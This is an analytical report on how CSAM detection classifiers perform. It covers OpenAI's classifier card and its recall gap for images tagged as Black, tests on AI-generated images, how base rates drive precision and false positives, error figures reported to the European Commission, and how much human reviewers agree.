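OpenAI's card explains that precision changes with the share of images that are abusive, so it can be very different on a test set and on real traffic. Tests on stored images, which the card calls offline evaluation, measure recall more reliably. Recall carries over if the abusive images in the test resemble those that people actually upload. On users' real uploads, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

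Besides its main score, the classifier produces a separate signal for whether CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has this signal, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The card reports performance on photographs and generated images separately, so readers can see any difference between them.

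According to ROOST's summary of the limitations OpenAI lists, the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. The youngest children can't report images of themselves to a service such as Take It Down, so they depend more on detection. The lack of video testing matters because the number of AI-generated videos is growing much faster than the number of stills.

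### The gap in recall for Black children

The card also breaks recall down by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the miss rate for the other groups.

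Chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless the sample was tiny. Even with 100 images tagged as Black, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, which would still leave a large gap.

The best-known cause of such gaps is a shortage of training examples. If most of the children in the training images have light skin, some of the classifier's weights may depend on it, just as the dog classifier's weights could depend on grass. The network that computes the embedding may have the same problem, since it usually learns from a much larger set of ordinary pictures that has its own imbalances. Poor lighting could make the gaps worse, because badly exposed photos lose more detail in dark skin.

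The mix of ages could also differ between groups. A classifier might catch 90% of images of older children and 50% of images of the youngest, whatever their race. If the youngest make up 10% of one group's images and 70% of another's, recall is 86% for the first group and 62% for the second. That is about the size of the gap on the card, but it requires a very uneven mix, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Breaking recall down by age and race together would show how much of the gap comes from age.

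Or the classifier may rank the images correctly but give those of Black children somewhat lower scores, so that more of them fall just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would recover many of them but would also produce more false positives for everyone. If the missed images score close to zero, only better training will help.

The racial tags are imprecise. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure what a person looks like. Random mistakes in the tags would tend to make the groups look more alike than they are, so the true gap could be wider than the published one. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement.

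They also expect other CSAM classifiers to have similar gaps, since researchers have repeatedly found them in text moderation and image filtering, but nobody outside the companies can check. François and colleagues report that fewer than five classifiers for novel CSAM are on the market, and that two of them, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, make up the overwhelming majority of the outside tools platforms say they use.

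Thorn's tool covers images, videos and text. Google's gives each file a review priority, and a higher priority means the file is more likely to be CSAM, according to OpenAI's developer guide. Neither comes with a model card. François and colleagues list what a safety engineer typically can't find out about such products: how much AI-generated CSAM they miss, how skin tone and gender affect the results, whether they work as well on video as on stills, and often which of the two designs the maker chose. Only OpenAI has published figures on racial differences, so its classifier is the only one with a known racial gap.

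### When the pictures are generated

A classifier trained mostly on photographs may do worse on generated images, which can differ in texture, lighting and composition. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on.

Distribution shift can harm a classifier in two ways. It may lower the scores of all generated images, so that abusive ones still score higher than innocent ones but no longer reach the threshold. A service can fix this by lowering the threshold. Distribution shift may also leave the classifier unable to tell abusive images from innocent ones, and then no threshold will help. A statistic called AUC-ROC distinguishes these cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive image scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

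In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) measured recall and AUC-ROC for three general moderation tools. They produced images with five openly available generators, some from ordinary news captions and some from harmful versions of those captions. Eight people labelled a sample of 1,500 images, with at least four votes on each. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

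| | Precision | Recall | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexually explicit images** | | | |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 98.2% | 30.4% | 0.92 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7% | 70.7% | 0.83 |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 10.0% | 20.1% | 0.50 |
| **Violent images** | | | |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 93.4% | 68.6% | 0.94 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 93.7% | 63.4% | 0.81 |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 59.3% | 37.2% | 0.79 |

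OpenAI's tool has much lower recall than Amazon's Rekognition on sexual images but a higher AUC-ROC, which means it ranks the images better but flags very few of them. It caught about 56 of the roughly 184 explicit images and raised one false alarm, while Rekognition caught about 130 and raised about 70. Lowering the threshold for OpenAI's tool would have closed much of the gap in recall. ShieldGemma, by contrast, ranks sexual images poorly. It flagged about a quarter of the innocent images and only a fifth of the explicit ones, so its flags were of no use to a moderator.

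Recall was low partly because the researchers counted even "mild" sexual content as unsafe, and mild images made up almost a third of the explicit ones. But even if every image OpenAI's tool caught was moderate or extreme, it would have caught only about 44% of the moderate and extreme images.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues think that distribution shift probably contributes to the misses. They can't confirm this from their experiment, because they didn't run the same tools on comparable photographs, and one of their results points the other way. Among images from prompts for sexual content, people judged 54% of those from one mostly unrealistic generator to be explicit, and OpenAI's tool flagged 46%. For the generator with the most realistic output, people judged 66% to be explicit and the tool flagged 10%. (The human figures come from 50 images per generator and the tool's from a larger set,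 so the comparison is rough.) If unfamiliar-looking pictures were the main difficulty, the tool should have missed more of the explicit images from the unrealistic generator. Perhaps that generator, which its makers adapted for explicit content, produced cruder images that were easier to recognise. Either way, recall can vary several-fold between generators, so a good result on last year's generated images is weak evidence of how well a tool will do on next year's.

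UnsafeBench, a 2025 benchmark by Backes, Zannettou, Zhang and colleagues, contains about 10,000 annotated images, some from the real world and some AI-generated, so researchers can compare a classifier's performance on each. The team found that the two kinds differ in quality, style and layout, which makes the classifiers less effective.

Both studies concern general categories such as sexual or violent content, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to CSAM. OpenAI's general moderation model has a category for sexual content involving minors, but it works only on text. If a developer submits an image without text, the model returns a score of 0 for that category, which the developer could mistake for a sign that the image is safe. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to this model and offers the CSAM classifier separately. The model's hate categories also work only on text,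 which mostly explains its 4.3% recall on hateful images in the October study.

A CSAM classifier can miss generated images because its threshold is in the wrong place or because it no longer reliably ranks them above harmless images. A service should check which problem it has before paying for a new classifier.

### Three questions about one image

There are three separate questions about a file: whether it is abusive, whether an AI system made it, and whether it shows a real child. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

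| Image | Abusive? | AI-made? | Real child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph of abuse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generated abuse image of an invented child | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generated fake nude of a classmate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generated picture of an invented child's birthday party | No | Yes | No |
| Holiday snapshot of a child | No | No | Yes |

The CSAM classifiers in this section address the first question, which people often confuse with the second. For example, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that Amazon's "Generative AI" reports came from matches against known CSAM of real victims.

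OpenAI's separate signal addresses the second question, and Google has deployed classifiers that identify AI-generated CSAM and tag it automatically. Neither company's figures can be compared with those for the general-purpose detectors that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested on their labelled images. Every image in that test was generated, so an ideal detector would have scored them all close to 100%. The researchers tested two versions of each of three detectors, one trained on generated images of everyday scenes and one trained further on social media images that included explicit content.

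| Detector | Average score on safe images | Average score on extreme images |
|---|---|---|
| SPAI, original | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| SPAI, further training | 81.4% | 97.3% |
| RINE, original | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| RINE, further training | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| NPR, original | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| NPR, further training | 60.0% | 73.1% |

The original detectors did worse on extreme images than on milder ones, but after further training they did better on the extreme ones. Giakoumoglou and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that detectors need more varied training data, which seems right. But a good detector should respond to traces of the generator and ignore the subject, so its scores shouldn't rise as the images become more extreme. If most of the explicit images in the new training data were generated, the detectors may have partly learned to treat explicit images as AI-made. The test couldn't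 show whether this happened, because it included no real explicit photographs.

With CSAM, that tendency would put the "AI-made" tag on photographs of real abuse. Even a small error rate would matter. If ten of 1,000 abusive images were generated, roughly the IWF's share for 2025, a detector that recognised nine of the ten and mislabelled 5% of the photographs would tag nine generated images and about 50 real ones.

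None of these tools can answer the third question, though an analyst, a parent or a school sometimes can by recognising the child. Even a correct "AI-made" tag doesn't help, because the fake nude of the classmate would carry the same tag as the image of a child who doesn't exist.

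## What false positives cost when the target is rare

In the last section's final example, most of the "AI-made" tags were wrong because photographs vastly outnumbered generated images. A CSAM classifier on an ordinary service has the same problem on a far larger scale, because almost everything people upload is innocent.

### From prevalence to precision

Suppose a service checks N files. Write π for the prevalence, r for the recall and f for the false-positive rate. There are πN abusive files, of which the classifier flags a share r, and (1 − π)N innocent files, of which it flags a share f. Dividing the abusive flags by all the flags cancels N and leaves Bayes' rule:

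precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For the earlier table of 1,000 files, both terms in the denominator come to about 0.009, which gives the same 50% as counting did.

The same rule is easier to use as odds:

true flags : false flags = π/(1 − π) × r/f

The odds that a flagged file is abusive equal the odds for any file on the service multiplied by the ratio of the classifier's recall to its false-positive rate. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that ratio is 800. If the odds start at 1 to 100,000, a flag raises them to only 1 to 125.

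If a service receives 100 million uploads a day and 1 in 100,000 is abusive, it receives 1,000 abusive files a day. A classifier with 80% recall flags 800 of them and misses 200.

| False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | about 100,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 800 | about 10,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.001% | 800 | about 1,000 | 44% |
| 0.0001% | 800 | about 100 | 89% |

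Better recall would hardly change the precision in the first row. A classifier that caught all 1,000 abusive files would still have a precision of only 1%. To reach 99% precision at 80% recall, the service would have to limit false flags to about eight a day, or one for every 12 million innocent uploads.

The rows describe different classifiers, not different settings of one classifier. Raising the threshold on a single classifier reduces false flags but also loses some of the 800 true ones.

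One in 100,000 is an invented figure, but real services can have even lower rates. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or about 1 in 370,000. The actual share must be higher, particularly since Microsoft didn't report using a classifier for new material. Still, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 26,000 false flags a day on that traffic, as many as the CSAM items Microsoft found all year. LinkedIn found one abusive image that year among more than 22 million from the EU. Even a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.001% would have wrongly flagged about 220 of those images.

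The European Commission confuses precision with the false-positive rate when it reports that Thorn's classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Neither figure implies the other. With a recall of 80%, both can be true only if about 11% of the files are abusive, which might be true of a test collection but not of an ordinary photo service.

The same classifier can still sort a hotline's reports very well, which Rodriguez and colleagues list among the uses of such models. Abuse is common there, as it was on the seized hard drive in the earlier example. If 69% of the items are abusive, the share that the IWF confirmed in 2025, the classifier from the first row would have a precision above 99.9%. In practice its precision would be somewhat lower, because the innocent files that reach a hotline look more like abuse than holiday photos do and would be flagged more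 often.

### When a flag justifies acting

Whether 44% is good enough depends on what the service does with a flagged file. Let p be the probability that a particular file is abusive. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against an innocent file, and C_FN the cost of failing to act against an abusive one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

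p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false positive and a miss are equally bad, the service should act when the probability that an item is a target is above 50%. If a miss is 999 times worse, the service should act when that probability is above 0.1%.

The next table applies the rule to four actions that software could take automatically. The costs are invented, and one unit is the cost of a moderator opening one innocent file.

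| Automatic action | Cost if the file is innocent | Cost of not acting if it is abusive | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to a moderator | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Block the upload | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Close the account | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Report the user to the police | 9,900 | 100 | 99% |

Failing to send an abusive file to a moderator is a serious error because nobody may ever look at it again. In the other three rows, a moderator will look at the file anyway, so waiting does harm only until then. If an abusive upload isn't blocked in the meantime, other people can see and copy the image, whereas wrongly blocking an upload only stops an innocent user from posting one picture. Wrongly closing an account can take away someone's email and years of photographs, and a mistaken police report can lead to a search of their home.

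In the hypothetical, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an average of 0.8% of flags are correct, which justifies only a moderator's review. At a rate of 0.001%, the average is 44%, which also justifies blocking the upload, but not closing the account or calling the police. A single threshold for all four actions would therefore be wrong for at least three of them.

The risk that a missed report may leave a child with an abuser arguably outweighs any inconvenience to an innocent user, which is a good reason to send doubtful files to moderators. It is a weaker reason to report them automatically, because false reports also harm children by taking up the time of officers trying to find abused children. If the hypothetical service reported every flag at the 0.1% rate, it would send more than 36 million false reports a year, far more than all the reports the CyberTipline received in 2025. ROOST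 notes that organisations applying for OpenAI's free classifier must show that they can both review and report flagged content.

Precision is an average over all flags, so it can be a poor guide to the individual files the rule concerns. The 1,800 flags at the 0.001% rate might consist of 900 with high scores, of which 700 are abusive, and 900 with lower scores, of which 100 are. Precision would then be about 78% in the first group and 11% in the second, although the average is 44%. A service that wants to close accounts automatically needs to know the precision among the files with the highest scores.

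The classifier's score isn't p either. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a collection that is half abusive, so that 98% of the files scoring 0.98 are CSAM, which is odds of 49 to 1. On a service where 1 in 100,000 files is abusive, the odds for the same score are 49 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.05%. By the table above, that is too low to justify even a moderator's time. To reach the 10% needed for blocking, the service would need a score threshold of about 0.9999.

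### Whose pictures produce the false flags

The false-positive rate is an average over all innocent files, but some are more likely to be flagged than others. A photo of a bridge has almost nothing in common with CSAM, so its score should stay near zero. A photo of a toddler in the bath, or of a rash that a parent wants a doctor to see, shows a child without clothes, so it shares much of what the classifier learned to look for. Such a picture is innocent because of who took it and why, which the pixels often don't show.

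Suppose that 100,000 of the 100 million daily uploads are innocent pictures of this kind, and that they account for 900 of the 1,000 false flags at the 0.001% rate. The false-positive rate for these pictures is then 0.9%, or about 1 in 110, while the rate for everything else is about one in a million. If the errors are independent, a parent who uploads 50 such pictures has roughly a 36% chance of at least one false flag, compared with about 1 in 20,000 for someone who uploads 50 pictures of bridges. The advertised rate of 0.001% is correct for the service as a whole, but it is too low for the parent's pictures and too high for the pictures of bridges.

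False positives are a more persistent problem for adults who look young. If software mistakes a 20-year-old woman for a 15-year-old girl in one picture, it will probably do so in the next, since her face hasn't changed. A system that flags images showing both nudity and an apparent minor would then flag any sexual image she posts. Independent errors would be spread across many users, but these recur for the same person, who may have to prove her age repeatedly.

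A false flag on a family photograph also does more harm than one on a photograph of a bridge. A stranger sees an intimate picture of somebody's child, and the reviewer is more likely to repeat the classifier's mistake because the picture does show a naked child. So the people with the highest false-positive rate also tend to have the highest C_FP.

These explanations follow from how classifiers work, but little public data shows how large the differences are. The racial gap that OpenAI disclosed is in recall, so it measures how often the classifier misses abused children, not how often it flags innocent people. Gaps in these two rates can even go in opposite directions. If a classifier gives lower scores to all pictures of Black children, it will miss more of their abuse but flag fewer of their families' innocent photos. François and colleagues point out that the few companies selling these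 classifiers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests, since buyers have few alternatives and find it costly to switch.

### OpenAI's classifier on real uploads

Using images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT, OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old tool while finding about the same amount of abuse, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second estimate follows from the first, because if the old tool flags 100 images and the new one flags 52, with the same number of abusive images in each set, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.9.

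These ratios limit what the precision can have been, though they don't determine it. The new tool's 52 flags can contain at most 52 abusive images, so the old tool's 100 flags can't have contained many more than 52. At least about 48% of the old tool's flags must therefore have been wrong.

The reduction in false flags depends on where the old tool was in that range. If 10 of its 100 flags were correct, false flags fell from 90 to 42, or by about half. If 50 were correct, they fell from 50 to 2. Since both tools found about the same number of abusive images, the comparison doesn't show how many they both missed.

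Three companies that tested the classifier early published results, which Newsroom America also reports. The percentages look comparable but measure different things.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts AI image and video generators | 72% | Share of high-confidence flags that reviewers confirmed as novel CSAM |
| invideo AI, which makes a video generator | 1 in 4 | Share of flagged cases that led to a ban |
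| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | 90% | Share of cases with sexualised drawings or animations of children that the classifier detected |

Only fal's figure is a precision, and it covers only the flags with the highest scores. The result is impressive for new material, but it depends on how common such material is among the files fal checks. If the material were ten times rarer on another service, and the classifier worked equally well there, the odds that a flag is correct would fall from 72:28 to 7.2:28, a precision of about 20%.

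The rate at invideo AI understates precision if the company lets some users off with a warning or can't tell who was responsible, and overstates it if some bans were for other offences. SafetyKit's 90% recall is encouraging, because a classifier trained on photographs could easily miss drawings, but a tool that flagged every drawing would have 100% recall. All three results cover only the classifier's own flags, so they exclude easy hash matches.

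### What companies reported to the European Commission

The European figures cover private messages and webmail. A temporary EU law let companies scan these but required those that did to report how often their tools were wrong. The European Commission found that the companies calculated their error rates in different ways.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the ratio measures | Detection method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
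| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags that reviewers did not confirm | Hash matching only |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on | All methods combined |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action | Tools for new CSAM and grooming |

None of these figures is a false-positive rate as defined here, because none divides by the number of innocent files. Google's, the closest to a useful measure, is the share of flags that were wrong (1 minus precision). In 2024 it was 10 files out of 1,834. Google left its classifiers out, so the figure doesn't measure how well they find new images.

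Meta's 0.12% is 1,800 restored items out of 1.5 million. That figure includes an error only if the user appealed and Meta agreed, so if one in ten wrongly accused users appealed, the true share would be about 1.2%. Users appealed against about 76,900 of the 1.5 million actions, and 2.3% of those appeals succeeded, compared with 4.6% in 2023 and 12.8% in 2022. Meta may have made fewer mistakes or judged appeals more strictly, and the figures don't show which. The European Commission warned in its first report, in 2023, that reversal rates don't necessarily correspond to false positives in the statistical sense.

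Meta's figures for 2022 covered only media matching. Its later figures combine every method Meta used. If most of the 1.5 million items were matches to known images, a high error rate among classifier flags would barely change the combined figure.

Yubo's error ratio is the only one of the three that excludes matches to known images, but it covers both pictures and conversations. Of the 4,484 cases that Yubo identified in 2024, only 742 concerned new CSAM. If moderators confirmed all 4,484, an error ratio of 13% implies about 670 wrong flags. The precision for new CSAM could then be anywhere from about 53%, if all the wrong flags were for CSAM, to 100%, if they were all for grooming.

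In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer takes Yubo's rates to mean that the software flagged thousands of innocent users. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning. The number is plausible, since the same calculation gives about 2,600 wrong flags over the two years. But the moderators took no action on these cases, so the cases are poor evidence that users wrongly ended up in police files. Breyer also argues that the tools must be even less accurate than the table suggests because the ratios leave out human review. But review should correct some of the software's errors, so the results after review should be more accurate than the ratios suggest.

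Review doesn't remove all false positives, however. In 2024, Google reported 503 accounts for sending CSAM and reinstated 19 accounts after appeals. The 19 may not all be among the 503, and Google may have had other reasons for reinstating some of them, but 19 out of 503 is 3.8%, a much larger share than the 0.54% of files that its reviewers rejected.

A small result from LinkedIn in the earlier report shows the base-rate problem on real traffic. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn processed 8 million images and videos from the EU. Its reviewers examined 75 as potential CSAM and confirmed 31, of which six were known and 25 were new. If software flagged all 75, its precision was 41%. The 44 wrong flags are about one in 180,000 innocent files, which is better than the second-best row of the hypothetical table. Even so, more than half of the flags were wrong, because there was so little CSAM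 to find.

### Why the police figures are higher

Breyer puts the "actual error rate" at 50–75%, and attributes this figure to the German police and Ylva Johansson, a former EU commissioner. That would be about 103,000 to 154,000 of the 205,728 reports Germany received from NCMEC in 2024. An error rate that high needs explaining if Google's reviewers confirm more than 99% of its hash matches.

Police assess whether a report describes a crime under their own law that they can investigate, and a correct flag can fail that test. Sweden told the European Commission that not all the reports it received reflected crimes under Swedish law, and that several reports about one user may become a single police case. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, or roughly one for every five reports. The reports that did not lead to a new case were not all false alarms, since some were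 duplicates and others may have lacked enough information to find anyone.

Police figures also combine hash matches with classifier flags, reports from users and suspected grooming. A figure of 50–75% is therefore a better guide to the burden on the police, who have to open a report to find out that it is irrelevant, than to a classifier's precision. It doesn't show that scanning software mistakes holiday photos for abuse most of the time. Being named in one of those reports can still harm an innocent user, even if the software made a correct match.

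### The dispute over "millions of errors every day"

In 2023, an international group of academics published an open letter against an EU plan to make scanning compulsory. They predicted that scanning messages in the EU on just one app would mean "generating millions of errors every day". The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that uses image matching to get CSAM removed from the web, published a reply by its IT director, *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*. The director asks what the estimate could be based on, since the academics themselves wrote that nobody had evaluated the tools openly and objectively.

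When almost no files contain the target material, the number of false flags is close to the number of files multiplied by the false-positive rate. This prediction can be tested without knowing the exact prevalence.

| False-positive rate | Items a day needed to produce one million errors |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 billion |
| 0.001% | 100 billion |
| 1 in 180,000 (LinkedIn, 2021) | 180 billion |
| 1 in 50 billion (the claim for PhotoDNA) | 50 quadrillion |

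Suppose an app has 200 million users in the EU who each send 40 messages a day, or 8 billion in total. Software that checked every message, including text, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 8 million a day, as the academics predicted. At 0.001%, it would wrongly flag 80,000. If it checked only images, and one message in 20 contained one, the figures would be 400,000 and 4,000. The prediction is reasonable for a classifier that checks everything with a false-positive rate of around 0.1%, but far too high for a more accurate one that checks only images.

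Meta's figures show that hash matching doesn't produce a million false positives a day. Meta acted on 3.6 million items involving EU users in 2023, or just under 10,000 a day. Even if every one of those had been a mistake, the total would be only about 1% of a million a day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection is therefore right that, after years of PhotoDNA scanning, "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". But the EU proposal also covered new images and grooming, which need classifiers, and PhotoDNA's good record with known images doesn't show that a classifier would do as well.

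The charity does address new material. It points out that Google's classifier processes millions of images a year and argues that companies presumably use it because it works. That is fair evidence that the tool finds some new abuse. It isn't evidence about false positives, because a company may be happy to use a tool with 5% precision if it has enough moderators to check the flags. (How many files moderators can check is the subject of the next section.)

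The academics demanded an "acceptable number" of errors but never specified it, and the reply's stronger point is that if the number is zero, no speed camera or airport scanner would pass either. People keep using those and set up procedures so that a false alarm doesn't ruin anyone's life. The cost rule supports this, since 80,000 errors a day might be tolerable if each took a few seconds of a moderator's time, but would be indefensible if each led to a police report. These procedures have to be in place before the scanning starts, though, and they have to handle the actual number of errors. To keep the imaginary app below 1,000 errors a day, its software would need a false-positive rate below one in 8 million, and LinkedIn's 2021 figure is more than 40 times that.

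The academics thought the only way to reduce errors to an acceptable level was to scan only where there was prior suspicion. The charity objected that "acceptable" was again undefined, but Bayes' rule shows why targeting would help. Suppose a service ran its classifier only on accounts that had already uploaded confirmed CSAM, and that one in ten of their other files was abusive. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 99%, compared with 0.8% on all uploads. But targeting would lower recall across the whole service, because the classifier would never scan the files of people who only generate new images and so have no earlier match to arouse suspicion.

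## What human reviewers decide and how much they can review

Careful procedures can stop a false flag from harming an innocent user, but people have to carry them out. With hash matching, if three people each verify an image once and users later upload it 1,000 times, those three judgements are enough to detect every upload. A classifier flags images that nobody has judged yet, so the same three people would have to make 3,000 judgements to review 1,000 different flagged images.

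### How many people have to agree

NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before its hash goes on the shared list, but not every organisation does this. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations, including police forces, hotlines and a consortium that shares hashes of terrorist content. Five of the seven maintain hash databases, and the researchers anonymised these five as A to E.

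| Organisation | Matching votes needed | Can reviewers see earlier votes? | Hashes in database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three | No | 2–10 million |
| B | No fixed rule | Unknown | 2–10 million |
| C | Three | Yes | Under 500,000 |
| D | One or more, depending on the image | Sometimes | 2–10 million |
| E | Two (formerly three) | Yes | Over 10 million |

C's database is small because it accepts only severe abuse of real children who look younger than 13. D requires several votes when a child might be 14 or older, since those cases are the hardest. E dropped its third vote after an internal evaluation found that it added little. One interviewee called triple verification a "massive waste of time and reviewers", while another preferred a smaller database with fewer mistakes to a larger one. Seven interviewees favoured two votes in future, and seven favoured three.

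The effect of each extra reviewer's vote can be estimated for the hypothetical service with 100 million uploads a day. Its less accurate classifier flags 800 abusive files and about 100,000 innocent ones. Suppose each reviewer recognises 90% of the abusive files, mistakes 1% of the innocent ones for abuse, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Reviewers who must all agree | Abusive files confirmed | Innocent files confirmed |
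|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 648 | 10 |
| 3 | 583 | 0.1 |

The second reviewer prevents 990 false reports and loses 72 abusive files. The third prevents about ten and loses another 65. (A keeps disputed files in the queue for more votes, which should recover some of these.)

Reviewers' mistakes aren't independent, because the same ambiguous pictures confuse everyone. If reviewers can see earlier votes, they may also copy each other. A second reviewer who accepts the first verdict half the time would leave about 505 innocent files confirmed instead of ten. The value of a second or third vote therefore depends heavily on how much reviewers follow each other. Rottier and colleagues tested this with the Dutch National Police.

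### The Dutch police experiment

A police expert had already classified 2,031 images and videos, chosen to cover a range of ages and severity. Two colleagues who do this work every day then sorted the same files into CSAM, animal pornography and "other". They judged 1,000 of them without being able to see earlier votes. For the remaining 1,031, they could open a tab that showed how others had voted.

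The reviewers agreed on 89.4% of the files when they voted blind and on 97.1% when they could see earlier votes. Raw agreement can be misleading, though. Two people who label 99% of files "other" at random will agree on about 98% of them without looking at any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label, then

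κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the blind condition it was 0.670, which, with the 89.4% raw agreement, implies a chance agreement of about 68%. That would happen if both reviewers put roughly 80% of the files in the same category (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The reviewers achieved about two thirds of the 32 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance.

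| | Kappa, voting blind | Kappa, seeing earlier votes |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

Nearly all of the improvement was on images. Reviewers mostly agreed about videos anyway, because a video contains more evidence, but they were more often unsure about a single image. However, the two conditions used different files, so part of the improvement may have come from an easier second batch.

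Rottier and colleagues could compare all three votes only in the condition where reviewers saw earlier ones, because the police system didn't give access to the first vote in the blind condition. All three reviewers agreed on 91.6% of the files and split on the other 8.4%. The researchers go too far in discussing this 8% as a possible false-positive rate, because a split vote doesn't show who was right, and the dissenter may have been the one who correctly recognised abuse. Reviewers would probably also have disagreed more often if they had voted blind.

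### Do visible votes add information or conformity?

Higher agreement is good if reviewers learn from each other's votes, but bad if they only copy them. The researchers went through 49 disputed files with the two reviewers to find out why the pair had disagreed.

The most common reason was series recognition. Under Dutch case law, a picture that shows no abuse can still count as CSAM if another picture in the same series does show abuse. A reviewer who knows the series from an earlier case will recognise the setting or a logo, while others will see a harmless photo. In these cases, a second reviewer may learn from a colleague's vote that the series is known.

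The next most common reasons were the child's age and whether the pose or camera angle was sexual. A colleague's vote on these questions is only another opinion. One reviewer admitted checking others' answers in doubtful cases, and reviewers were more likely to go along with someone they knew and trusted. But they insisted they wouldn't confirm an image they couldn't defend in court.

One of the two reviewers agreed with the others 96.2% of the time when voting second and 98.0% when voting last, which is a small sign of conformity. There was also some evidence against conformity. About 116 files were contested in this condition, but the two reviewers seem to have disagreed with each other on only 37. In most contested cases, then, they must have agreed with each other and overruled the colleague who voted first.

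The experiment can't distinguish copying from learning, because it defined the correct answer as the one on which all three votes agree. Both raise agreement, so both raise measured accuracy. A better test would use files with a firmly established answer, show reviewers a deliberately wrong vote on some of them, and count how often they follow it. Until someone does that, I would treat 0.670 as the better measure of how consistently experts judge these files on their own, and 0.893 as partly a measure of influence.

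### What a classifier learns from these labels

When the Dutch reviewers only suspected that someone was underage, they chose "other". That's reasonable for evidence in a trial, but a classifier trained on those labels would learn to give low scores to pictures of older teenagers, including pictures that are CSAM.

The reviewers also found age harder to judge in people of some ethnicities, and one mentioned a person of Asian appearance. If reviewers choose "other" when they are unsure, children from those groups will be under-represented among the confirmed examples. This could contribute to racial gaps in recall like the one OpenAI disclosed, although nobody has shown that it does.

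Labelling images by the series they belong to causes the opposite error. If a harmless-looking picture is labelled CSAM because of its series, the classifier learns either to recognise the room in it or to treat harmless pictures as abuse. Developers could avoid this by recording why a reviewer confirmed each image and training only on images that themselves show abuse. They could also keep the individual votes, so that an image on which experts split two to one isn't simply labelled CSAM in the test set.

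Generated images remove some of the evidence that reviewers rely on. A new image of an invented child belongs to no known series, and the child has no date of birth for an investigator to find. Reviewers have to decide from apparent age and framing. Along with series, these were the things the Dutch experts disagreed on most.

### From flags to working hours

Suppose each judgement takes 30 seconds, every flag needs three judgements, and a reviewer can spend six hours a day making them. The hypothetical service would then need the following staff for each day of the week.

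| False-positive rate | Flags a day | Reviewer-hours a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1,800 | 45 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 100,800 | 2,520 | 420 |

Both classifiers find the same 800 abusive files, so the extra 412 people would spend their time looking at innocent pictures.

The thirty-second figure is a guess, and reviewers under pressure can go much faster. One of the Dutch experts reported going through 120,000 images in a day, or about four a second over eight hours, and added, "I probably missed something".

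If the service with the less accurate classifier employs only eight reviewers, they can check fewer than 2% of its flags. If they checked flags in random order, they would find about 15 of the 800 abusive files. The company would do better to raise the threshold until the classifier produces only as many flags as eight people can handle. But then the number of staff determines the threshold, and the company won't review a file with a 0.1% chance of being abusive even if the cost rule justifies reviewing it.

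When reviewers work through a ranked queue from the top, the score of the last file they reach each day becomes the threshold for review. That threshold rises whenever someone is ill or uploads increase.

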